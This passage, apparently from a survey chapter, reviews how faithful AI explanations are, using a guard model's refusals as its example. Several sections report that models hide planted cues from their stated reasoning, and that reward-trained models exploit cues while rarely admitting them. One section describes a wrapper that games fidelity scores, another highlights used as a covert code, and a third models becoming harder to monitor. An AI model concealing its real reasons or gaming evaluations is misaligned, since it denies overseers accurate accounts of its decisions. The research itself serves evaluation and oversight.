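| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation has the best value in one column of the table. Deleting words 1 to 4 separately lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. The first explanation assigns the words exactly these values, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two words, 1 and 2, score only 0.05 on their own, the worst sufficiency in the table. Adding word 3 raises their score to 0.95, and adding word 4 instead raises it to 0.90. Words 2 and 3 score highest on their own, at 0.35, and deleting words 3 and 4 lowers the score the most.

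Shanklin and colleagues argue that the rankings differ because each measure tests a different claim, so a better measurement procedure would not bring them together. A highlight may mean that the decision depended on these words, or that these words were enough for it. An attribution may be a forecast of how the score will change. The instruction to represent the model accurately leaves open which of these claims an explanation makes.

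To show where the choices lie, they rewrite eight published measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, differ in the altered input and in whether a falling score counts for or against the explanation. All eight measures use the model's behaviour to assess an explanation, so on this view the people who use them agree about what fidelity is but fill in an incomplete requirement in different ways. The choice between measures needs a reason based on how the explanation will be used. The analysis covers only measures that change the model's input and not the model itself.

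Rankings of attribution methods also shift with the measure in ordinary experiments. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a 2026 paper, tested a new attribution method on Llama and Mistral models. The method came second and third when words were deleted in order of importance, and did slightly worse when they were restored in that order. It did better on the paper's own measures, which use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The paper's explanation is that the method spreads its scores over many words, so a little noise can swap their ranks.

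### What a credit-denial notice settles

Shanklin and colleagues use US credit law to show how the purpose of an explanation can shape what it must contain. A lender who turns down an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules says these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. This amounts to a legal requirement of fidelity. It is meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct an error.

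Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce such notices for a machine-learning model. They group related inputs into factors such as credit history. They then compare the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and use Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

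Here the purpose of the explanation settles one choice fairly well, the reference profile. The notice is meant to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, so the applicant should be compared with someone who only just qualified. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation does this, using people at or slightly above the passing score. This comparison is also more useful to the applicant than one with an ideal borrower, because she needs to know what separates her from approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference who only just qualified, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input.

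An explanation's purpose does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise her risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

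Ranking a lender's factors by what happens when each one changes alone fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. The message about the murdered battery has this structure, so deleting its two alarming words one at a time would make both look harmless. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes give reasons on both sides, and that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to defend it.

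No comparable rule exists for the programmer's message, but similar reasoning applies. If the explanation is meant to help her get an answer, the natural comparison is with a message that would barely pass, such as the same question with "stop" in place of "kill". An empty message would be a less useful comparison for her.

### Scoring a refusal

All these formulas need a number s(x), which a chatbot's refusal does not supply. A common solution is to change the prompt and measure the probability the model then assigns to its original reply. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* scores its deletion tests this way, assuming that removing important words makes the original reply less probable.

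The probability of a whole reply shrinks with every token, so replies of different lengths need some adjustment. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, average over the tokens. Their work is on models that answer questions about images, but the formula carries over to refusals:

s(x′) = exp[(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

Here x′ is the altered prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the original reply. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a refusal of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is the cube root of 0.432, or about 0.76. If deleting "kill" lowers the first probability to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, the score falls to about 0.29.

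Real refusals are longer, and the formula feeds the model the earlier part of its own refusal at each step. Once "I'm sorry, but I can't" is in place, the rest is likely to follow regardless of the prompt. In a refusal of 50 tokens, the same drop in the first token's probability, from 0.9 to 0.05, would lower the average by only about 6%. A developer could mostly avoid this problem by scoring just the first few tokens, where the model commits to refusing. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that use the log-probability of a single generated token.

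The likelihood of a response also depends on its wording. If the refusal mentions Python, deleting "Python" from the prompt makes that exact refusal less likely, even if the chatbot would still refuse in other words. The word would then seem important to the decision when it only affected the phrasing.

Another test is to have the model write a new reply and check whether its decision has changed. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), which tests the reasons that models cite for their own decisions, records whether the output changes but not by how much. For models that do not reveal probabilities, *Sentence-Level Attribution* uses a second model to judge whether the new text still supports the original sentence. On a dataset of biographies, removing the important sentences had a limited effect because the models could write something plausible from what they had learned in training. A chatbot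 might likewise keep refusing because of its training, even after the important words are removed. For refusals, checking whether the model still refuses each altered prompt and measuring the likelihood of the opening tokens would probably be more informative than averaging over the whole reply.

### Damaged text

Deleting "kill" from the programmer's message leaves "How do I a Python process that hangs?", and the sufficiency test leaves only one word. The guard saw few such messages in training, if any, so part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 may be a reaction to broken English. There is no way to tell from the number alone.

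Small deletions can have large effects for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) deleted single tokens from questions and ran GPT-5.2 a hundred times on each version. The model always answered one question correctly, but its accuracy fell to about zero when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". A comprehensiveness test would therefore treat "hard" as the most important word in the question.

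*From Plausible to Actionable* concludes that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models, for two reasons. The first is that a model may ignore the input and answer from its own knowledge, in which case deleting words shows nothing. This is less of a concern for a guard, because it judges the message itself. But a guard may lean towards "unsafe" by default, and then the highlighted words can look sufficient for the verdict when they contribute nothing. The second reason is that altered inputs provoke behaviour the original would not, and this fully applies to guards.

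### Natural replacement words

One remedy is to replace the highlighted words with other words instead of leaving a gap. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained small language models as editors to do this. An attribution method chooses the most important 10% of the words, and the editor replaces them with natural text meant to change the tested model's answer. If the answer stays the same, the editor replaces another 10%, up to half of the text. The best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest replacements to change the answer.

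They first checked how unnatural the altered texts were to the model under test, Google's Gemma 2B. A text counted as unnatural if the model rated it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. For the general-purpose version of Gemma, deleting words made 20% to 81% of the texts unnatural, depending on the attribution method. Replacing words with a special blank token made at least 93% unnatural, while the editors made only 1% to 11% unnatural.

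For a version of Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had trained on the task itself, the share was below 3% with every removal method. They attribute this to earlier findings that such training reduces a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to detect odd text. The result offers only limited reassurance about guard models, which also have specialised training, because a guard that no longer detects broken English may still give it an arbitrary score.

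With the general-purpose model, the three editors also produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, while the rankings from deletion and blanks had little in common. Several well-known methods did poorly. On film-review sentences, with the specially trained model and one of the editors, an average of 33.5% of the text had to be replaced when a simple gradient method chose the words, compared with 44.6% when they were chosen at random. Integrated gradients was no better than random, at 45.7%. With the general-purpose model, no method consistently beat random choice on news topics.

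The editor changes what the test measures because it is meant to reverse the decision, so the new words may carry strong evidence of their own. In a flagged message, it could replace a neutral word with one so reassuring that the guard lets the message through, and the neutral word would look decisive. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a version of this problem, that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. Replacing "kill" with "stop" is a fairer test, but someone has to decide that "stop" is the right neutral word.

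### Random highlights and two removal methods

Removing any words may lower the score by damaging the text, and removing random words measures this effect. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each highlight with 50 random highlights of the same size, using two removal methods. The first deletes the words outside the highlight, and the second replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that give away the answer.

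They also correct for what the model would say about an empty text. The share of the original score that a highlight preserves is

(s(x_R) − s(empty)) / (s(x) − s(empty))

The guard scores the full message 0.90 and "kill" alone 0.85. If it scores an empty message 0.10, "kill" alone produces 0.94 of the increase from the empty message's score to the full message's. If it scores an empty message 0.80, that share is only 0.50. Sufficiency is 0.05 in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference.

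In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. When the other words are deleted, the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive" keep 79% of the signal and beat 46 of 50 random highlights (92%). When the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the same highlight keeps 39% of the signal and beats random highlights 68% of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient highlights on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were gradient highlights. They describe these explanations as worse than random, which is too strong for most of them, since several were within two points of 50% and only two were below 40%. "No better than random" is a fairer description and still a serious criticism.

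The choice of removal method could reverse a result. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, attention highlights for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters won 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement, while a Qwen model's highlights won about 77% of the time under both. Switching methods moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. But on long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a review leaves little that makes sense.

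They recommend reporting results for both deletion and replacement and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, though other methods are possible. When they tried blank tokens on GPT-2, the win rate for attention was about 13%, compared with 60% under deletion. Agreement between deletion and replacement is evidence that a result does not depend on one kind of damage, but it cannot rule out a bias that both share.

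Raw comprehensiveness looks especially weak when compared with random controls. In a separate comparison that highlighted steps of a model's written reasoning, a cut-off of 0.5 on raw comprehensiveness disagreed with the win rate in 44% of cases. Nearly all of these cases passed only on the raw score. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a raw score of 0.86 on film reviews but a win rate of 20%, because removing random steps did at least as much harm. The same caution applies to results for guards, such as the finding in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) that deleting all the cited passages lowered the average unsafe score by 0.439 to 0.808.

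Short messages allow few random controls. The programmer's question has nine words, so a one-word highlight can be compared with only eight others. Basu and Chakraborty calculate a p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance, by adding one to the number of random highlights that do at least as well, then dividing by one plus the number tried. Even if "kill" beats all eight alternatives, p is 1/9, or about 0.11. A developer would need many flagged messages to show that the explanation method beats chance.

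### Training on the altered inputs

Earlier researchers adapted the model to the altered text instead of making the text more natural. They retrained or fine-tuned the model on texts with missing words and then ran the deletion test. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. A developer who wants to know why the deployed guard flagged a message would therefore be testing a different guard.

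*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids the objection by training the model on altered inputs from the start. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, is trained to restore words that have been replaced with a special mask token, which ordinary chatbots lack. Anywhere from a few to nearly all of the words are masked. The model therefore learns to treat the mask as missing information, and replacing "kill" with it produces a kind of input the model has seen throughout training.

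The loss in ability seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those were not the strongest models of their time, so it is unclear whether a leading chatbot could be built this way.

Familiar inputs make a deletion test meaningful, but an explanation can still fail it. The team's four interpretability measures concern the model's internal concepts, not its word scores. The team computes those scores using integrated gradients on a path from the mask to the actual word, and describes the points on the path as states the model was trained on. In training, though, each position holds either a word or the mask, so the blends in between are new to the model. Masking a word and recording the change in the output would make better use of the training.

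### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency without giving better explanations. Their method works because texts with deleted words are easy to recognise, which lets a model behave normally on real inputs and differently on test inputs.

A wrapper around an existing classifier can bring sufficiency and comprehensiveness close to their best possible values without changing predictions or highlights on real inputs. The wrapper uses a second model trained to detect whether the input is a complete text, a highlight alone or a text with its highlight removed. It sends complete texts to the original classifier. It assigns full confidence to the original answer when given a highlight alone, and zero confidence when given a text without its highlight.

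The experiments used BERT classifiers and highlighted the top 10% of the words. With the wrapper, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89 on film reviews, and that of integrated gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The classifiers' accuracy did not change. Even random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65 on the film reviews, where LIME, the best of the genuine methods, scored 0.38 without the wrapper. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions, which gives it an advantage on a deletion test.

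A wrapper like this takes deliberate effort, so a good score alone is no reason to suspect one. The risk matters when the score becomes a target. A company that must show an auditor high comprehensiveness could train its guard on fragments until the score is high enough, perhaps without thinking of this as cheating. Comparison with random highlights might not expose such training, since the detector can learn to react only to one method's highlights. Natural replacement words should make it harder for the detector to recognize an altered message, because the message then looks like any other.

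A fidelity test can be gamed even if it uses a model trained on masked text. Hsia and colleagues showed this for EVAL-X, in which a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, tries to recover a system's answer from the highlight alone. They got the best possible scores by using highlights as a code. For instance, a system could highlight a full stop whenever its answer is "positive" and a comma whenever it is "negative", and the separate model would learn to recover the answer every time. A guard that produces its verdict and highlight together could in principle learn a similar code, and its highlights would pass the test without containing any evidence. Anyone who read a few of them would notice the problem, because punctuation is not evidence that a message is violent.

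## Fidelity of explanations the model writes itself

Suppose the guard that flagged the programmer's message also writes a reason: "The user appears to intend harm, and the policy on violence forbids helping." A developer cannot run the deletion test on this reason, because the message contains no intention or policy to delete. Sun notes that written explanations can go beyond the text of the input. They can refer to a rule, a guess about the user or something the model learned in training. The developer could still delete "kill" and see whether the score changes, but she would be testing her own guess at what the reason refers to.

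Asking for a reason can also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* points to experiments in which models became less accurate when the prompt also asked for an explanation. A guard may therefore flag different messages when it also explains itself than when it only returns a label. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) avoid this by collecting the decision first. They then open a new conversation, show the model the same input and its decision, and ask for an explanation. However, the model is then explaining a decision it has been shown, much as an outsider would.

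A chain of thought comes before the verdict, so researchers can edit it and see whether the verdict changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably had not needed the reasoning it wrote. Scores for dependence on the reasoning ranged from under 10% to over 60% across tasks. Such tests require written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it, part of a trend described in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

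A verdict can also depend on written reasoning that omits what triggered the verdict. Two other tests can reveal this omission. One deliberately introduces an influence on the verdict and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The other checks whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's decisions on related inputs.

### Planting a cue

The cue test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). As Wang and colleagues recount, one question asked whether the sentence "LeBron James took a corner kick" was plausible. It is not, because James plays basketball and corner kicks belong to football. In one version of the test, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user said they thought the answer was A. Models often moved towards the suggested answer, and the suggestion typically did not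 appear in their written reasoning. Turpin's team used the fall in accuracy as their measure.

Later studies count admissions instead:

admission rate = (changed answers whose explanation admits the cue) / (all answers the cue changed)

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for exploiting cues, the models used the cues more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

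Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue, then again with cues pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed answer key. Young counted a cue as influential if the model changed its answer to the suggested option, which happened in 20% to 45% of the cued runs, depending on the model. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the influence. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained almost none of the variation between models.

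The same test works on a guard model. Suppose the guard allows "How do I stop a Python process that hangs?" but flags the message when the developer adds "My manager thinks this question is dangerous." If the guard's written explanation mentions only the risk of disabling computer systems, it omits the sentence that changed the verdict.

### What counts as an admission

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader definition of admitting a cue. The choice of definition is a serious problem for the test, because Young got very different results when he scored the same explanations with a second method. That method accepted any explanation containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three language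 models.

| Cue | Admission rate, Claude judge | Admission rate, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Depending on the scoring method, the professor's opinion is either one of the cues that models hide most or the one they admit most readily, probably because the methods measure different things. An explanation can mention the professor, go through some calculations and present the professor's answer as their result. The phrase search counts this as an admission, but the Claude judge might not, because it was instructed to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Young compared the two methods with each other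 but not with human labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate. An admission rate is hard to interpret without the judge's instructions, and differences of ten or twenty points between studies may mean very little.

The cue may not have caused some of the changed answers either. An unsure model might switch to the suggested option because the prompt got longer, and its explanation would then be right not to mention the suggestion. *CRoS* (2026), a method for training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this risk by testing only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. It also uses open-ended questions, since a model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by chance. A guard has only two verdicts, so the developer would need a control, such as adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length and measuring how often the verdict changes.

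It also matters where the admission appears, because many models write their reasoning in a separate block that users may never see, followed by an answer. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 responses that had followed a cue and searched both parts for words related to it. Both parts contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the reasoning did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had cue-related words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers.

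The search is crude because one cue's list includes "consistent" and another's includes "evaluation", and long reasoning can easily contain either word for unrelated reasons. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter for refusals. The programmer sees only the final message, so she may get an incomplete reason even if the developer could find a better one in the log.

Results for commercial chatbots are no more reassuring. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions, a hint towards a wrong answer made Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini switch to that answer in 72% to 82% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, while the other two almost never did.

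### Influences that nobody planted

A cue such as a stolen answer key is rare in real use. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that ordinary inputs already contain. They had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. For each task, a language model read 30 inputs and proposed characteristics that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. The researchers' system then wrote two versions of every tested input for each characteristic, one with the characteristic and one without it or with its opposite.

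Arcuschin and colleagues reported a characteristic as an unmentioned influence if it met two conditions. First, the decision had to flip significantly more often in one direction than in the other, after correcting for the number of characteristics tested. Second, the characteristic had to appear in the model's reasoning for at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. They call these influences biases, meaning only that they shift decisions systematically. Some may be legitimate reasons that the model didn't state.

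In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women when only names and pronouns changed, and their explanations mostly didn't mention this preference. More surprisingly, two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and one preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. The shifts were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

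In one of the loan results, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Someone who saw only one of the applications would find its explanation reasonable and could miss the influence of religion.

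This is strong evidence about the explanations as a group and weaker evidence about any single one. The published effect and p-value imply that roughly 350 of the 2,500 loan decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If religion influenced decisions in only one direction, many of the flips must have had another cause, perhaps variation between runs. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out religion may be accurate.

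The method can find deliberately hidden influences. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain characteristics, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and never reported an open one as hidden. But it can test only the characteristics that a language model proposes, and the rewritten inputs may differ in more ways than intended. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed characteristics for this reason.

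The definition also counts dismissing a characteristic as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast, which discussed applicants' demographics far more than the other models, described them in loan decisions as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A guard whose verdicts depended on the user's religion could write that religion played no part, and this test would count the false denial as disclosure. A developer who borrows the method should count denials separately.

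### Predicting related decisions

Another weakness of planted cues as a long-term test is that they work only on models that fall for them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that stronger models increasingly resist such cues, leaving too few changed answers to study. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The medical study suggests that some commercial chatbots still fell for planted cues, but a test that does not depend on tricking the model would be better.

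Theirs starts from the idea that an accurate explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The reader sees an input and the model's decision, then predicts the decision on a related input, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised gain is

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Without the explanation the reader gets 30 out of 100 predictions wrong, and the explanation removes 9 of those errors. Dividing by the original error rate helps when comparing models whose decisions are easy to guess with models whose decisions are not. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

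For the guard, the related inputs might be "How do I kill a zombie process?" and "How do I kill a wasp nest?" If the guard's explanation for its flag is that the user asks about killing, a reader would expect it to flag both. If it does not flag the first, the explanation is wrong about how the guard decides, or at least leaves out an exception.

The choice of related inputs can determine the result. If they differ too much from the original, the reader needs to know what the model assumes about the world, which the explanation does not cover. If a program writes them, they may be unrealistic. Mayne and colleagues therefore took real records from seven datasets, for tasks such as diagnosing heart disease, predicting who will leave a job and choosing whom a self-driving car should hit. Each related record differed from the original in at most two characteristics. They tested 18 models on 7,000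 pairs of records. The readers were five language models, four of them among the 18 tested.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so in the best cases the explanations removed about a third of the readers' errors. The results were similar when the readers saw the model's chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

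Larger models did not always explain themselves better. Among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the gain rose with every increase in size, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion. But Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the highest gain of any model, and the larger Gemma models had slightly lower gains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28.4%, compared with 33.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues conclude that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size matters much less beyond a modest level of ability.

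### Misleading explanations and moral questions

Explanations can help on average even when some of them mislead readers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after reading it. This was true of 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% of those from the leading commercial models.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the stated principle could not have been the whole reason for its first choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar with the same question.

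Most of the evidence from the other tasks suggests that models don't mislead mainly to conceal social bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the characteristics most relevant to the task.

The average gain also varied greatly by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma models had negative gains. One of them reached −30.4%, so readers would have done considerably better without its explanations. Refusing a request often involves a moral judgment too, so explanations of refusals may be less informative than explanations of diagnoses. None of the seven datasets contains safety decisions. A guard's verdict would suit the test well because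 it is a yes-or-no decision. A chatbot's refusals are free text and would first need sorting into categories, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending the test to free text as an open problem.

### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help a reader simply by being sensible. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements did slightly worse for all five families of models being explained. Their average gains ranged from 28.0% to 33.2% across these families, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The difference within each family was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

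Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage looks real, but a model with no access to the one it was explaining provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The readers therefore learned mostly how a capable model would normally approach the case. That helps a developer predict what a guard will flag next, but it is much less useful for finding a fault peculiar to that guard, which an outside explainer would be unlikely to guess.

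The size of the gain also depends on which model reads the explanation. Without explanations, the readers too often predicted that the model would change its answer, and the explanations partly corrected this error. The two strongest readers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made fewer such errors without explanations. Their accuracy rose by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Their normalised gain was also smaller, at a little under a quarter compared with a third. Normalising does not remove the effect of the reader, so a comparison between two guards needs the same readers for both.

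No explanation can prevent every error in predicting a model's answers, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a reader who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of only 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

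### Three assumptions behind altering the input

*From Plausible to Actionable* is much more sceptical. It argues that models have no access to the process that produces their outputs, because they write explanations the same way they write anything else. It also argues that the usual fidelity tests cannot establish whether these explanations are faithful. Those tests alter the input and compare the outputs, and they rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, before models of this kind were widely used.

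Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so matching behaviour would be evidence of matching reasoning. But models that perform equally well can give substantially different explanations. Even a single language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt again, so a test based on one run may judge an explanation faithful or unfaithful by chance.

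Under the prediction assumption, which applies the same idea to inputs, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It is hard to decide which inputs count as similar. Removing a comma or changing the capitalization can change a model's answer, even though a person would consider the two prompts the same. If the guard's verdict flips after the developer adds a sentence about her manager, the cause may be the content of that sentence or merely the presence of an extra sentence.

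The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Deletion tests rely on this assumption, which fails when either of two words can trigger a flag, as in the earlier message about murdering a battery. As an example of models ignoring their input, *From Plausible to Actionable* cites models that kept predicting a text's sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed it.

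This last example is less damaging to the tests than it seems. If an explanation attributes a review's positive label to the word "gorgeous", and the model still labels the review positive without that word, the result is a reason to doubt the explanation. The paper concedes that such a result can be read as evidence of infidelity. The objections about chance and sensitivity are practical, and the paper advises accounting for these sources of variation. Repeated runs and neutral changes to the prompt would do much of this.

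The objections also apply to some tests more than others. Cue tests depend heavily on the prediction assumption, because they attribute a changed answer to the added text. The prediction test does not need the linearity assumption, because its related inputs can differ in two characteristics at once and the reader can consider how they interact. It does assume that the model treats similar cases in much the same way. If a guard had one rule for Python and another for Java, an accurate explanation of a Python flag could mislead a reader about Java. *From Plausible to Actionable* does not discuss prediction tests, on the grounds that they are rooted in fidelity and plausibility, so it does not directly answer Mayne and colleagues.

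The two papers disagree most clearly about self-knowledge, where the experiment is stronger evidence than the general argument. A model with no information about its own decisions should not explain them better than an equally capable outsider, but models in all five families did, by 2 to 4 points. That advantage is far from enough to show that a model can report why it refused something. The sceptics still care about fidelity, because they want explanations that help people act and accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

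### Training models to admit influences

If models' explanations leave out what influenced their answers, training might correct this. Cheah and colleagues tried it on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, using pairs of inputs that differed by one insertion. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that he did it to be helpful. With "secretly" inserted, the answer changes to say that he wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy here because it changed the answer, but should not if the answer had stayed the same.

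The admission rate considers only the cases where a cue changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every cue, influential or not, would get a perfect rate. To correct this, Cheah and colleagues used the correlation, across all cases, between whether a cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If 100 inserted cues change the answer and 100 do not, and the explanations mention 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the correlation is 0.60. It is zero for a model that always mentions the cue and for one that never does.

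They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet a goal. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence. The correlations were near zero before training. They rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen when the insertions were words such as "secretly". For inserted opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the reported figures are 0.664 and 0.607.

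The improvement carried over to new datasets, with correlations of up to 0.691, but hardly to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 when the insertion was someone's opinion. Training it on opinions did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do this but still failed to mention the influence when asked to explain their decisions, and often wrote that the word had had no effect. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills. The paper gives the same three figures, 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691, for this training as for the reinforcement learning, although the two sets of figures measure different abilities. One set may be a mistake, so the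 results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

Some of the higher correlation may also come from changes in the models' decisions instead of more faithful explanations. Cheah and colleagues identified the influential insertions once, using the original model, and kept those labels throughout training, so the decisions could have shifted towards the old labels. They acknowledge this but did not measure the shift or check whether the models still performed their tasks as well. The explanations became shorter too, which lowers the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but gives an auditor less to read.

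The weak transfer between kinds of influence is the most important result for a guard. A developer could train it to report when a manager's opinion changed a verdict and still not know whether it would report the influence of a user's religion or dialect. To find out, she would have to exclude some kinds of influence from training and use them only for testing.

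## Stability under rewording and repeated runs

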